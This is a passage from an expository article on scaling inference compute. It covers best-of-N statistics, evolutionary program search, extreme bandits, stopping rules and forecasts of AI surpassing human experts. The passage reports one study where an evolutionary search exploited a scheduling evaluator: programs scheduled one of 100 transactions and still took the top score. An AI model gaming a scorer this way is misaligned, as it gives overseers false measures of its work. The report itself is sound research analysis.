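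Changing the prompt changes the plan directly. *Nova* (2024), an idea generator unrelated to the *NOVA* theory, plans a new literature search before each round of ideas, and produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as it did without this planning. In the MLE-bench experiment, the normal prompt for each new draft included the earlier drafts and asked for something different. Drafts written this way can be even less alike than independent samples, because the model writes each one to differ from the earlier ones.

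Using several models adds only limited variety. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes only about a third of the gap to human papers. The models that Epoch AI ran on FrontierMath also mostly solved the same problems.

Variety can cost average quality. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that stronger, highly aligned models produce better individual ideas but add less variety with each further sample, so choosing a more varied generator may mean choosing a weaker one. For normal quality and a perfect selector, the trade is easy to calculate. Raising the standard deviation from σ to σ′ at the cost of lowering the mean by d pays off when

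(σ′ − σ)·e_N > d.

A 10% wider spread offsets a drop in the mean of 0.15σ at N = 10, 0.25σ at N = 100 and 0.49σ at N = 10⁶, but it offsets nothing when there is only one sample.

Adding a second model risks wasting only the samples spent on it. Suppose 100 samples have a correlation of 0.5 within each model and none between models. Drawing them all from one model gains 1.77σ. Splitting them evenly between two equally good models gains 2.03σ, and if the second turns out to be useless, the 50 samples from the first still gain 1.59σ.

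## Search that builds on its best samples

The growth laws assume that all N samples come from one fixed distribution. A search that uses its early results to decide where to sample next changes that distribution, so the laws no longer limit what it can reach.

If output quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 10,000 independent draws is on average 3.85σ above the mean. A search could instead split the 10,000 draws into 100 rounds of 100. If each later round draws from a distribution centred on the previous round's winner, with the same spread σ, each round gains 2.51σ on average, and 100 rounds gain 251σ. Independent draws from the original distribution would need more than 10^13,000 samples to get that far.

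In this idealised case, smaller rounds are better still. A search that draws one sample at a time, and moves only when the new sample is better, gains about 0.4σ per draw, or 4,000σ over 10,000 draws. However, it takes longer because the rounds can't run in parallel.

Building on partial success also helps with right-or-wrong problems. In an example from Epoch AI, a solution has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of being correct, so finding a correct solution takes 1,024 complete attempts on average. If a checker can confirm each step, the search can keep the correct steps and retry only the one that failed. That takes an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total.

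### What slows the climb

The example unrealistically assumes that every round regains the full spread. Early rounds usually fix the obvious weaknesses, which leaves later rounds less to fix. If each round has 90% of the previous round's spread, the total gain levels off at about 25σ. At 50%, it levels off at 5σ. The 100 rounds still beat the single batch of 10,000 if each round keeps more than about 35% of the previous round's spread.

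If quality has a ceiling, improvements must shrink as the search approaches it. A search can also get stuck well below the ceiling at a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves, even though a very different candidate would be better. More rounds of small changes won't help then, and the remedy is to start again from a different candidate.

Scoring errors matter more here than in best-of-N. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between rounds, each round gains ρσe_N instead of σe_N, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain per round. Errors do much more harm when an output exploits a flaw in the scorer and later candidates can inherit the exploit. In best-of-N, such an output spoils one selection, but here every later round may start from it.

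### Extreme bandits

The simplest adaptive search learns which of several fixed distributions to sample from. The distributions might come from different prompts, models or half-finished solutions. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The usual aim is the highest total payout, so the gambler looks for the machine with the highest mean. According to the survey *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024), Cicirello and Smith proposed the variant in which only the single best payout counts.

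The better source can differ between the two aims. Suppose source A has a Pareto distribution with α = 2 that starts at 1. Source B produces an output worth 0 nine times in ten, and otherwise draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 that also starts at 1. The mean is 2 for A and 0.3 for B. A also has the higher expected maximum up to about 840 samples, but beyond that B's is higher. With 10,000 samples, the expected maximum is 177 from A and 268 from B.

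Carpentier and Valko, in *Extreme bandits* (2014), give an algorithm for heavy-tailed sources called ExtremeHunter. They assume that each source's tail probability is close to C·x^(−α), with α above 1, in which case the expected maximum of n samples is approximately

(nC)^(1/α)·Γ(1 − 1/α).

The algorithm first samples every source a minimum number of times and estimates C and α for each. It then calculates a plausible upper limit for each source's expected maximum over the whole budget, and takes the next sample from the source with the highest limit. Poorly known sources have wide margins of error, which raises their upper limits, so they get more samples until the estimates improve.

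Carpentier and Valko measure the algorithm's loss against an oracle that samples only the best source from the start. For large n, the loss as a fraction of the oracle's result is at most proportional to n^(−b/((b+1)α)), where α is the value for the best source and b describes how quickly the tails approach an exact power law. With b = 1 and α = 2, taking 10,000 times as many samples reduces this bound tenfold. The user must supply b, because no method can reliably estimate it from the data.

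Reward-model scores appear to have roughly normal tails, so the power-law assumption may not suit language models. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) introduces another extreme-bandit algorithm, MaxUCB, which outperformed the earlier algorithms on benchmarks in automated machine learning.

### Scaling-Law Guided search

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the openings of a single model's answers. Their Scaling-Law Guided search uses the normal-tail forecast described earlier to decide which opening deserves more samples. For a budget of N samples, it:

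1. generates K openings, each 100 tokens long;
2. completes each opening m times and scores the results;
3. predicts the best score that N completions of each opening would reach;
4. spends the remaining N − Km samples on the opening with the highest prediction.

They set K to about N/(2m), so the first three steps use half the budget. At N = 1,000, that means about 65 completions for each of seven or eight openings.

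The method takes advantage of the similarity between samples. Completions of the same opening share its strengths and weaknesses, so sampling from only one opening gains less, but a search that compares openings can also select for those shared strengths. Suppose that openings differ in average quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that completions of each opening vary around its average with the same standard deviation. Ordinary best-of-N with 1,000 samples gains 4.6. If the search instead completes 50 openings ten times each and uses the other 500 samples on the one with the highest average, the chosen opening is about 2.1 better than a typical one, and the best of its completions adds about 3.0, for a total of 5.2. Best-of-N would need roughly 4,700 samples to match that.

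Li and colleagues prove more generally that, when the spreads are equal and N is large enough, their search with N samples does at least as well as best-of-N with N^1.125 samples. They also compare it with an oracle that knows every opening's distribution. If the upper tails are exactly normal and m is large enough, the search with N samples falls short of the oracle with N/(2m) samples by at most c·(log N)/√m, for some constant c.

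In the experiments, the search outscored best-of-N at every budget on three sets of competition problems, with both a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. On AIME 2024 at N = 1,000, the Llama model's total reward was 120.2 with the search and 92.9 with best-of-N. Selecting the opening by its tail instead of its average raised the total from 61.5 to 91.2 at N = 500.

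The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. For the Qwen model on AIME 2024, the paper gives the best-of-N total at N = 1,000 as 247.1 in one paragraph and 337.9 in the next. All the totals are sums of reward-model scores, so they don't measure whether the search found more correct answers.

### Evolving programs

Evolutionary program search comes closer to the idealised example, because each new candidate is a modified version of an earlier one. A language model receives one or more existing programs and proposes a change, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result. Good programs go into a database that supplies programs for the next prompts.

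FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, pioneered the method for mathematical discovery. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch divides its database into "islands" and puts high-scoring programs into the model's prompt. Separate islands keep one early success from taking over the search. FunSearch evolved short pieces of code, but *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that its successor, introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), evolves entire codebases.

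The number of samples per run varies widely. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, report about 150 model calls for a run of ShinkaEvolve, a later system designed to need few samples, and 204,800 candidates for a run of another system, ThetaEvolve. They also complain that most systems' published results show only the best of an unstated number of runs. FunSearch is an exception, with a reported success rate of 4 runs in 140. At that rate, it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success.

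Xing and colleagues tested what evolution adds by fixing the number of model calls and varying how they divided the calls between rounds and candidates per round. A single round is ordinary best-of-N. They tested small open models on three geometry problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square, and scaled the scores so that 1 equals the best published result. With 128 calls and an eight-billion-parameter model, the best division beat best-of-N by 0.119 on circle packing and by 0.102 on a problem about distances between points. On the distance problem, the advantage fell to 0.016 with more calls, once most runs were close to the ceiling.

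They fitted the remaining gap to the best published result with a formula for T rounds of N candidates:

log(gap) = β₀ + a·log T + b·log N + c·log T·log N.

When T = 1, this is the power law for independent draws below a ceiling. For circle packing with the eight-billion-parameter model, a is −0.60, b is −0.50 and c is close to zero. Doubling the number of rounds therefore cuts the gap by about 34%, and doubling the candidates per round cuts it by about 29%. For the distance problem, c is clearly negative, and a balance between rounds and candidates works best. Xing and colleagues suspect that the model rarely proposes the right type of algorithm for that problem, so a search needs many first drafts to get one that uses the right type.

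*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a similar advantage on a practical task, writing programs that manage a mobile network. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 64 proposals in each run. The evolutionary runs began with 16 independent programs, then made four changes in each of 12 rounds. They kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals.

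Simpler methods sometimes do as well as evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This method did not favour the best programs, so selection does not explain its success. Gideoni, Risi and Gal could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the counts are rather uncertain.

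The most likely explanation for the different results is that the models differ in strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a program that runs a good numerical search, so one independent sample may already contain thousands of trials. The small models that Xing and colleagues used probably needed several rounds to produce such a program.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that the formulation of a problem can matter more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. They suspect that 0.3521 was close to the best possible value under the old formulation, in which case more sampling within it could not have reached 0.3482.

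### More runs or longer runs

Separate evolutionary runs are independent, so F(x)^N applies again, where N is now the number of runs instead of samples. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used this formula to compare three search strategies at many budgets. They ran each strategy 40 times for 200 steps on five tasks, then calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and steps.

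The best way to divide a budget between runs and steps varied widely. With about 800 proposals for a scheduling task, one strategy did best with four runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. Some strategies stopped improving long before 200 steps. Rankings also changed with the number of runs. On a task about the cost of transferring data, the EvoX strategy had the lowest expected score with one run and the highest with 40. Many papers report only a single run, which makes a strategy that is usually mediocre but occasionally excellent look poor.

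The 40 runs also exposed a flaw in a scorer, which programs could exploit and pass on to later samples. One task asked for a program to schedule 100 database transactions quickly, but the evaluator never checked that the program had scheduled all of them. In two of the 40 runs, a strategy called AdaEvolve produced programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. Its best score was 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. A study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of these two. More runs make such exploits more likely to win, but also easier to notice, because the scores are so implausible.

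Xing and colleagues also found that runs with identical settings could reach solutions of very different quality, with some stuck at poor ones. To address this, they combined evolution with a bandit algorithm that gives more model calls to whichever of ten parallel runs look promising. Across eight combinations of model and task, this raised the average score by 12.3% over the best island-based system they tested.

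Newer systems try to keep their candidates varied or get more from each one. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to existing ones. *TurboEvolve* (2026) prompts the model for several distinct programs in one response. In *AgenticEvolve*, an agent runs its own experiments before it submits a candidate for formal scoring. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on the problem being solved. Sample counts are hard to compare across these systems because one sample may be a short program or hours of experiments.

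Simple systems can still do well. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that keeps only the best program found so far and makes one model call per step. The script broke ten records for packing circles at a total cost of $28.

### Ideas as combinations of earlier ideas

Economists have a general model of search that builds on its own results, because new technologies combine older ones. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 version, researchers draw ideas from a fixed distribution and the economy uses the best one found so far. If the distribution has a Pareto tail with exponent α, the best of K ideas grows as K^(1/α). Productivity therefore grows at rate g/α when the number of draws grows exponentially at rate g. For example, if the number of draws grows by 4% a year and α = 2, productivity grows by about 2% a year.

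Kortum's model depends on the Pareto tail. With an exponential tail, the maximum grows as ln K, so the same 4% growth in draws adds a constant amount each year, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The economist Jones removes this requirement by treating every idea as a recipe. With n ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are K = 2^n recipes, so the logarithm of K is proportional to n. If n grows exponentially, the best of K draws from an exponential distribution grows exponentially at the same rate. For a normal distribution, the best draw grows as √(ln K), so its growth rate is half that of n. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from a million to a trillion, and the expected best draw from 4.9 to 7.1 standard deviations above the mean.

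The table shows how the best idea grows in the two cases.

| Tail | K grows exponentially | K = 2^n and n grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | exponential growth | explosive growth |
| Lognormal | growth rate falls slowly to zero | growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | constant amount per year | exponential growth, at the rate of n |
| Normal | ever smaller amounts per year | exponential growth, at half the rate of n |
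| Gompertz | even smaller amounts per year | constant amount per year |

Jones tests the two models against patent data. Since a new draw sets a record with probability about 1/K, the number of records per year is the yearly increase in K divided by K. This rate is constant in Kortum's model but grows with the number of researchers in Jones's, because each record is a smaller improvement and steady growth requires more of them. Jones finds that US patents rose to 390,000 a year by 2019 and that breakthrough patents also increased, which favours the combinatorial model. But the comparison is loose, because what counts as a patent has changed.

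The model's weak point is how it treats the time needed to evaluate recipes. With 40 ingredients, adding one more creates a trillion new recipes, yet in the simplest version each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year, however many recipes each ingredient creates. Jones suggests that perhaps only the good ideas take time, and compares researchers with chess players, who find the best line of play among a rapidly growing number of possibilities without examining every one.

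Evolutionary program search is a small-scale version of the same process. The earlier programs in the prompt are the ingredients, and the language model takes the role of the chess player. How well the model can skip bad combinations determines whether the search can sustain the kind of growth Jones describes. If it had to generate and test every recipe, the computation required would grow as fast as K, and the returns would match those of independent draws.

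### Attempts behind the 2026 discoveries

AI systems solved many famous open problems in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. This count is like coverage with an unknown k, because it includes a problem if anyone solved it, regardless of how many systems tried or how often.

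Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results therefore required something other than a search for a single counterexample, even though counterexamples might seem well suited to massive sampling because a computer can often check them quickly.

In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Blind enumeration is therefore an implausible explanation, but repeated sampling from a model that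 already favours promising constructions remains plausible. No count of Fable's attempts seems to be public.

OpenAI's announcement that summer of ten solved problems has drawn the most discussion of failures, though little of it is firm. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Understanding AI found no good evidence on the rate but guessed that it was at most 1% to 5%. It also reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown had said attempts on other problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, failed. These figures are close to GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the list of Erdős conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom fixed in advance. They give the share of problems solved but not the number of attempts at each one.

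In October, OpenAI released 372 more results from an internal model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*), including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. That proof and some of the others come with certificates from the proof checker Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

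That makes it unlikely that the typical result came from a huge best-of-N run. A stronger model, guided search within one run, or both are more likely explanations. An agent can spend a long time testing ideas and building on the ones that work in response to a single prompt. The statement also doesn't cover prompts that failed. We can't separate the contributions of the model and the search without knowing how many problems were tried and how much computation was spent on each.

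Other results clearly involved guidance. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs and checks the reasoning by computer, solved nine open problems, as Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, worked with internal Claude models to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so a person may have provided some of the guidance.

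Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats results like these as proof that AI can contribute to research mathematics. It also offers a fixed set of open problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom do. AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems when Understanding AI made its estimate.

In biology, Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. That is roughly 20,000 agent-hours, but the number of attempts may differ because each agent could examine many candidates. How much people guided the search is disputed. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team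 had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the agents explored a region that someone had already chosen, and their number is weak evidence of how many agents an unguided search would need.

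## More samples compared with a better model

Drawing more samples can, to some extent, substitute for using a better model, and vice versa. The number of extra samples needed to match a better model depends on the tail of the quality distribution and on how many samples you already draw.

### Exchange rates

Suppose output quality is normally distributed and a better model raises the average by d standard deviations. The best of N samples then also rises by d. To match this, the old model must draw enough samples to raise its best output from x to x + d, where x is measured in standard deviations above its average. A normal variable exceeds x at least e^(dx + d²/2) times as often as it exceeds x + d, and x grows with N, so the required multiple of samples grows too. Matching a rise of one standard deviation takes about 26 times as many samples starting from the best of 100, and about 95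 times as many starting from the best of 10,000. If quality has an exponential tail instead, matching the same rise takes about 2.7 times as many samples at any large N.

A wider spread also becomes more valuable as N grows. Doubling the spread makes the best of 100 samples as good as the best of 2.2 million from the old model.

A Pareto distribution with α = 2 has no finite standard deviation, so improvements can't be measured in standard deviations here. Adding 1 to every output, which is half the average, barely helps at large N because the best outputs are already far above the average. Doubling the quality of every output has the same effect as taking four times as many samples, at any N. Lowering α from 2 to 1.5 makes the tail heavier, which helps more as N grows. The table shows by what factor the old model's sample count must increase to match each improvement.

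| Starting from the best of | Normal, average up 1σ | Normal, spread up 10% | Pareto, 1 added to every output | Pareto, α cut from 2 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 100 | 26 | 2.1 | 1.12 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 5.1 | 1.01 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 13 | 1.001 | 228 |

Here σ is the standard deviation of repeated outputs on one task. The standard deviation across a whole benchmark is usually larger, so matching a gain of that size would take more samples than the table gives.

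Better models also tend to cost more per sample. For example, one model might be 1σ better on average than another and ten times as expensive. If quality is normally distributed, a budget of ten cheap samples gives an expected best output of 1.54σ above the cheap model's average with the cheap model, and 1σ with the expensive one. At a hundred cheap samples the two are nearly level, at 2.51σ and 2.54σ, and at 10,000 the expensive model is ahead by 4.24σ to 3.85σ. The better model is therefore worth its higher price only when the budget is large.

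For right-or-wrong answers with a small success chance p, a model that doubles p is worth twice as many samples, however many you draw.

### When to stop sampling

Suppose each draw costs c, in the same units as quality, and the best output so far has quality y. One more draw improves on it by an expected

E[max(X − y, 0)] = ∫ F̄(x) dx, from y to infinity.

The expected gain from another draw falls as y, the best output so far, rises. The economist Martin Weitzman's *reservation value* τ is the value of y at which this gain equals c, the cost of a draw. The best policy is to keep drawing while y is below τ, since the expected gain exceeds c, and to stop once an output exceeds τ. The expected gain is then less than c and will stay that way, because y never falls.

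Each draw exceeds τ with probability F̄(τ), so the expected number of draws is 1/F̄(τ) and their expected cost is c/F̄(τ). The output kept is better than τ by the same amount on average, so the expected quality minus the expected cost is τ. The table gives these values for c = 0.01 and compares them with those for the best fixed N.

| Distribution | τ (expected net payoff) | Expected draws | Expected quality kept | Net payoff of the best fixed N |
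|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 100 | 5.61 | 4.19 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 78.5 |

A cost of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation for the first two distributions but a hundredth of the lowest possible quality for the Pareto, and these are not obviously comparable. The gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles is a fairer unit, since it is finite for all three. If each draw costs 1% of that gap, the expected numbers of draws are 29, 91 and about 14,000, so the large difference does not come from the choice of unit.

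If the cost per draw, c, falls tenfold to 0.001, the expected number of draws rises about eightfold for the normal, tenfold for the exponential and a hundredfold for the Pareto. Total spending on samples therefore falls slightly for the normal, stays the same for the exponential and rises tenfold for the Pareto. With a Pareto tail and α of 1 or less, the expected improvement is always infinite, so the rule never ends sampling.

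Weitzman's rule requires the distribution, which is unknown for a new prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents an algorithm that estimates it while sampling. The algorithm fits a curve to the reward-model scores above the median, makes an optimistic estimate of τ, and stops when the value of the best response exceeds that estimate. A response's value is the estimated probability that a user would accept it, which is set to 1 for every response above roughly the 99% quantile for its prompt.

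They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. In a version where the user sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed N of equal quality, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. These savings roughly match the theory for a known distribution. If that distribution is normal, the stopping rule needs 38 samples to reach the quality that a fixed N reaches with 60, a saving of 37%. The saving is 34% for an exponential distribution and 21% for a Pareto distribution.

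The results provide little evidence about heavy tails, because the method treats any response better than a one-in-a-hundred response as equal to it. The fitted curve also implies a Gompertz tail for the scores, which is much lighter than the normal tails that Li and colleagues found. This rule assumes the scores are accurate, whereas Yano's early stopping guards against scoring errors.

### Training compute and inference compute

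Developers can use more compute to train a better model or to run a model for longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents were small versions of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search during play, until no search remained.

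This surprised Andy Jones, who had expected inference to need much less compute than training. He suggests that search during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might come up.

However, a model is trained once but uses inference compute every time it runs. At the Hex exchange rate, a tenfold larger training run adds nine times the original training compute and cuts inference compute by fourteen-fifteenths. This reduces total compute if inference would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues more generally that developers can spread training costs over all later use, but can raise inference spending only until the model becomes too expensive to be useful.

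The Hex results also resemble a contest in which two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins with probability 2/3, whatever distribution the numbers come from. In the linear part of the Hex curve, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games. The match is not exact, because this model implies a gain of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, and the measured gain was about 500. Andy Jones treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence.

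Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a smaller language model can outperform a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks if it uses its inference compute well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which cites this result, cautions that such gains depend on the task and the method of search or verification. In Halder and Pehlevan's exactly solvable model, extra samples help more than extra training data when the reward model is good and the task is easy, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

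Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask which model to train if you know you will sample it repeatedly. The standard recipe, Chinchilla, uses about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A smaller model trained on far more data can take the same compute to train and much less to run. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so one attempt from a model with 901 million parameters takes about as much compute as 24 attempts from one with 37 million.

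The team compared models with equal training budgets and equal inference budgets. The small, heavily trained models had higher coverage on all eight tests. On simple arithmetic reasoning, a 37-million-parameter model solved 58% of the problems, compared with 18% for the best model trained by the standard recipe. The advantage remained after fine-tuning. But coverage assumes a perfect verifier, and on three of the tests even these small models solved less than 2% of the problems before fine-tuning. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, so the team did not test whether the same approach would work at the scale of frontier models.

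### Many short attempts or one long one

The same inference budget can cover many short attempts or one long chain of reasoning. The short attempts do much worse when a task requires a minimum length that none of them can reach. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that no model it tested could complete a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten runs of 3 million tokens each would all have failed, although together they would have used as many tokens as one run of 30 million.

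Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task where the loss from relying on many short chains of reasoning can be calculated. A model is given a list of links between points and must work out which of two targets is connected to the start. The route passes through a series of junctions, and a short chain succeeds only if it guesses the right way at every one. With d junction stages, the chance of that is 1/(3·4^(d−1)), or 1 in 768 for d = 5. About 530 short chains would give an even chance of at least one success. A model trained to explore and backtrack from dead ends solved the task every time with one longer chain.

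Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a similar result for an idealised searcher that can only follow links from points it has already found. Cutting its budget by a little more than a quarter can reduce its chance of success from nearly 100% to close to 50%, and the number of runs needed for a majority vote then grows exponentially with d. The result applies to this kind of task, and they expect parallel attempts to become the better use of compute once each chain is long enough.

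Longer reasoning has also beaten majority voting on more ordinary tasks. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested a Qwen model on difficult science questions, with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. At every budget, refining one line of reasoning beat a vote among parallel answers, by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points. *L1* (2025) found that voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning at the same token budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a large gap on tasks with many successive steps.

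The extra reasoning has to be useful, however. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy sometimes fell when models were made to continue after they had finished reasoning. With 16,000 tokens, parallel chains gave around 22% more accuracy than a single chain extended this way.

The best recent evidence on frontier models is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It compares two ways of spending a fixed number of tokens per task on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI: one run that used the whole budget, and ten runs that each had a tenth of it.

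| Benchmark | Total tokens | Success, one run | Success, ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |
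| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |

On the last three benchmarks, where models work with software tools over many steps, one long run did better than several shorter ones until the budget reached millions of tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, although the test had only twelve problems.

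In both columns, one correct submission counts as success, which assumes a perfect verifier. Single runs that failed rarely used their whole budget. A separate model ended any run that gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and on HealthBench nearly every run ended that way. So ten runs may do better partly because each one starts afresh, while a single run stops once it keeps repeating an answer.

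In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models either for several independent solutions or for a series in which each solution followed the model's earlier ones. Independent solutions did better in both mathematics and programming. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text did no harm, so prompt length did not explain the gap. When models could see their earlier solutions, they mostly repeated themselves and spent far fewer tokens on thinking. Because the study compared equal numbers of solutions rather than equal numbers of tokens, sequential solutions look worse than they would per token.

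Gu and colleagues removed most of the gap between revision and independent sampling by showing the models the errors from all the tests, including hidden ones that a real user would not have. With this feedback, revision caught up for two of the three models.

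## Forecasts of performance beyond the best humans

The growth laws seem to suggest that a model no better than the median professional should outdo the best professional, given enough outputs and a selector that recognises the best output. The best professional is the maximum of a large sample, everyone who practises the profession, and an AI system can produce a larger sample than any profession.

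If skill is normally distributed, the best of 2 million people is on average 5 standard deviations above the median. Suppose a model's outputs are on average as good as the median person's work and vary as much as people do. Then the best of 2 million outputs would on average match the best of those people. Two million is about ten times as many candidates as a ThetaEvolve run generates, so generating that many would be expensive but not absurd.

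Now suppose the outputs vary only half as much as people do. The best person is then 10 of the model's standard deviations above its average, and matching that person takes about 10²³ samples. Drawing them at a billion per second would take about three million years.

The table shows how many samples a model needs before its expected maximum equals the best of 2 million people.

| Model's average, in human standard deviations above the median | Samples needed with the human spread | Samples needed with half the human spread |
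|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | 10²³ |
| 1 | 18,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 440 | 600 million |
| 3 | 27 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 27 |

The forecast therefore depends far more on the model's average and spread than on the number of samples. It also depends on a part of the tail that nobody has observed. Li and colleagues' reward scores looked normal, but only down to the one-in-5,000 level. If the tail turned exponential beyond three standard deviations, a few thousand samples would not reveal it, and the 10²³ in the table would drop to about 4 trillion.

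### Why samples are not people

People in a profession differ in lasting ways, such as aptitude, training and the problems they have worked on. Samples from one model differ only because the software draws tokens at random, so their spread is closer to the difference between one person's good and bad days than to the difference between two people. If outputs pooled from many models and prompts vary as much as people do, and samples from the same model and prompt have a correlation of 0.75, then those samples have half the human spread. Measuring the actual ratio would require results from many professionals and many samples from one model on the same hard tasks.

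A person who performs 5 standard deviations above the median will be about as good on the next task, whereas the model has to draw another 2 million samples to reach that level again. A project with a hundred such tasks takes 200 million samples, plus a selector that can judge each task separately.

The comparison is also unfair to the person, who gets one attempt while the model gets millions. Suppose the best person's work varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and this person also keeps the best of 1,000 attempts. The target then rises from 5 to 6.6 standard deviations above the median, and even a model with the full human spread needs about 30 billion samples to reach it.

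However, a model may be far worse than the median professional at some parts of a job and better than anyone at others, so a forecast can come true for one task long before it does for the whole profession.

### Greenblatt's two models

A better model raises the average, which seems the more promising approach based on the table. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Greenblatt estimated how much this approach might achieve. The estimate uses *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold, or by six tenfold increases, in the first year after AI systems fully automated the research at an AI company.

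Developers could use each tenfold step in different ways. In the mix Greenblatt considers, a step gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and one of two possible improvements in quality.

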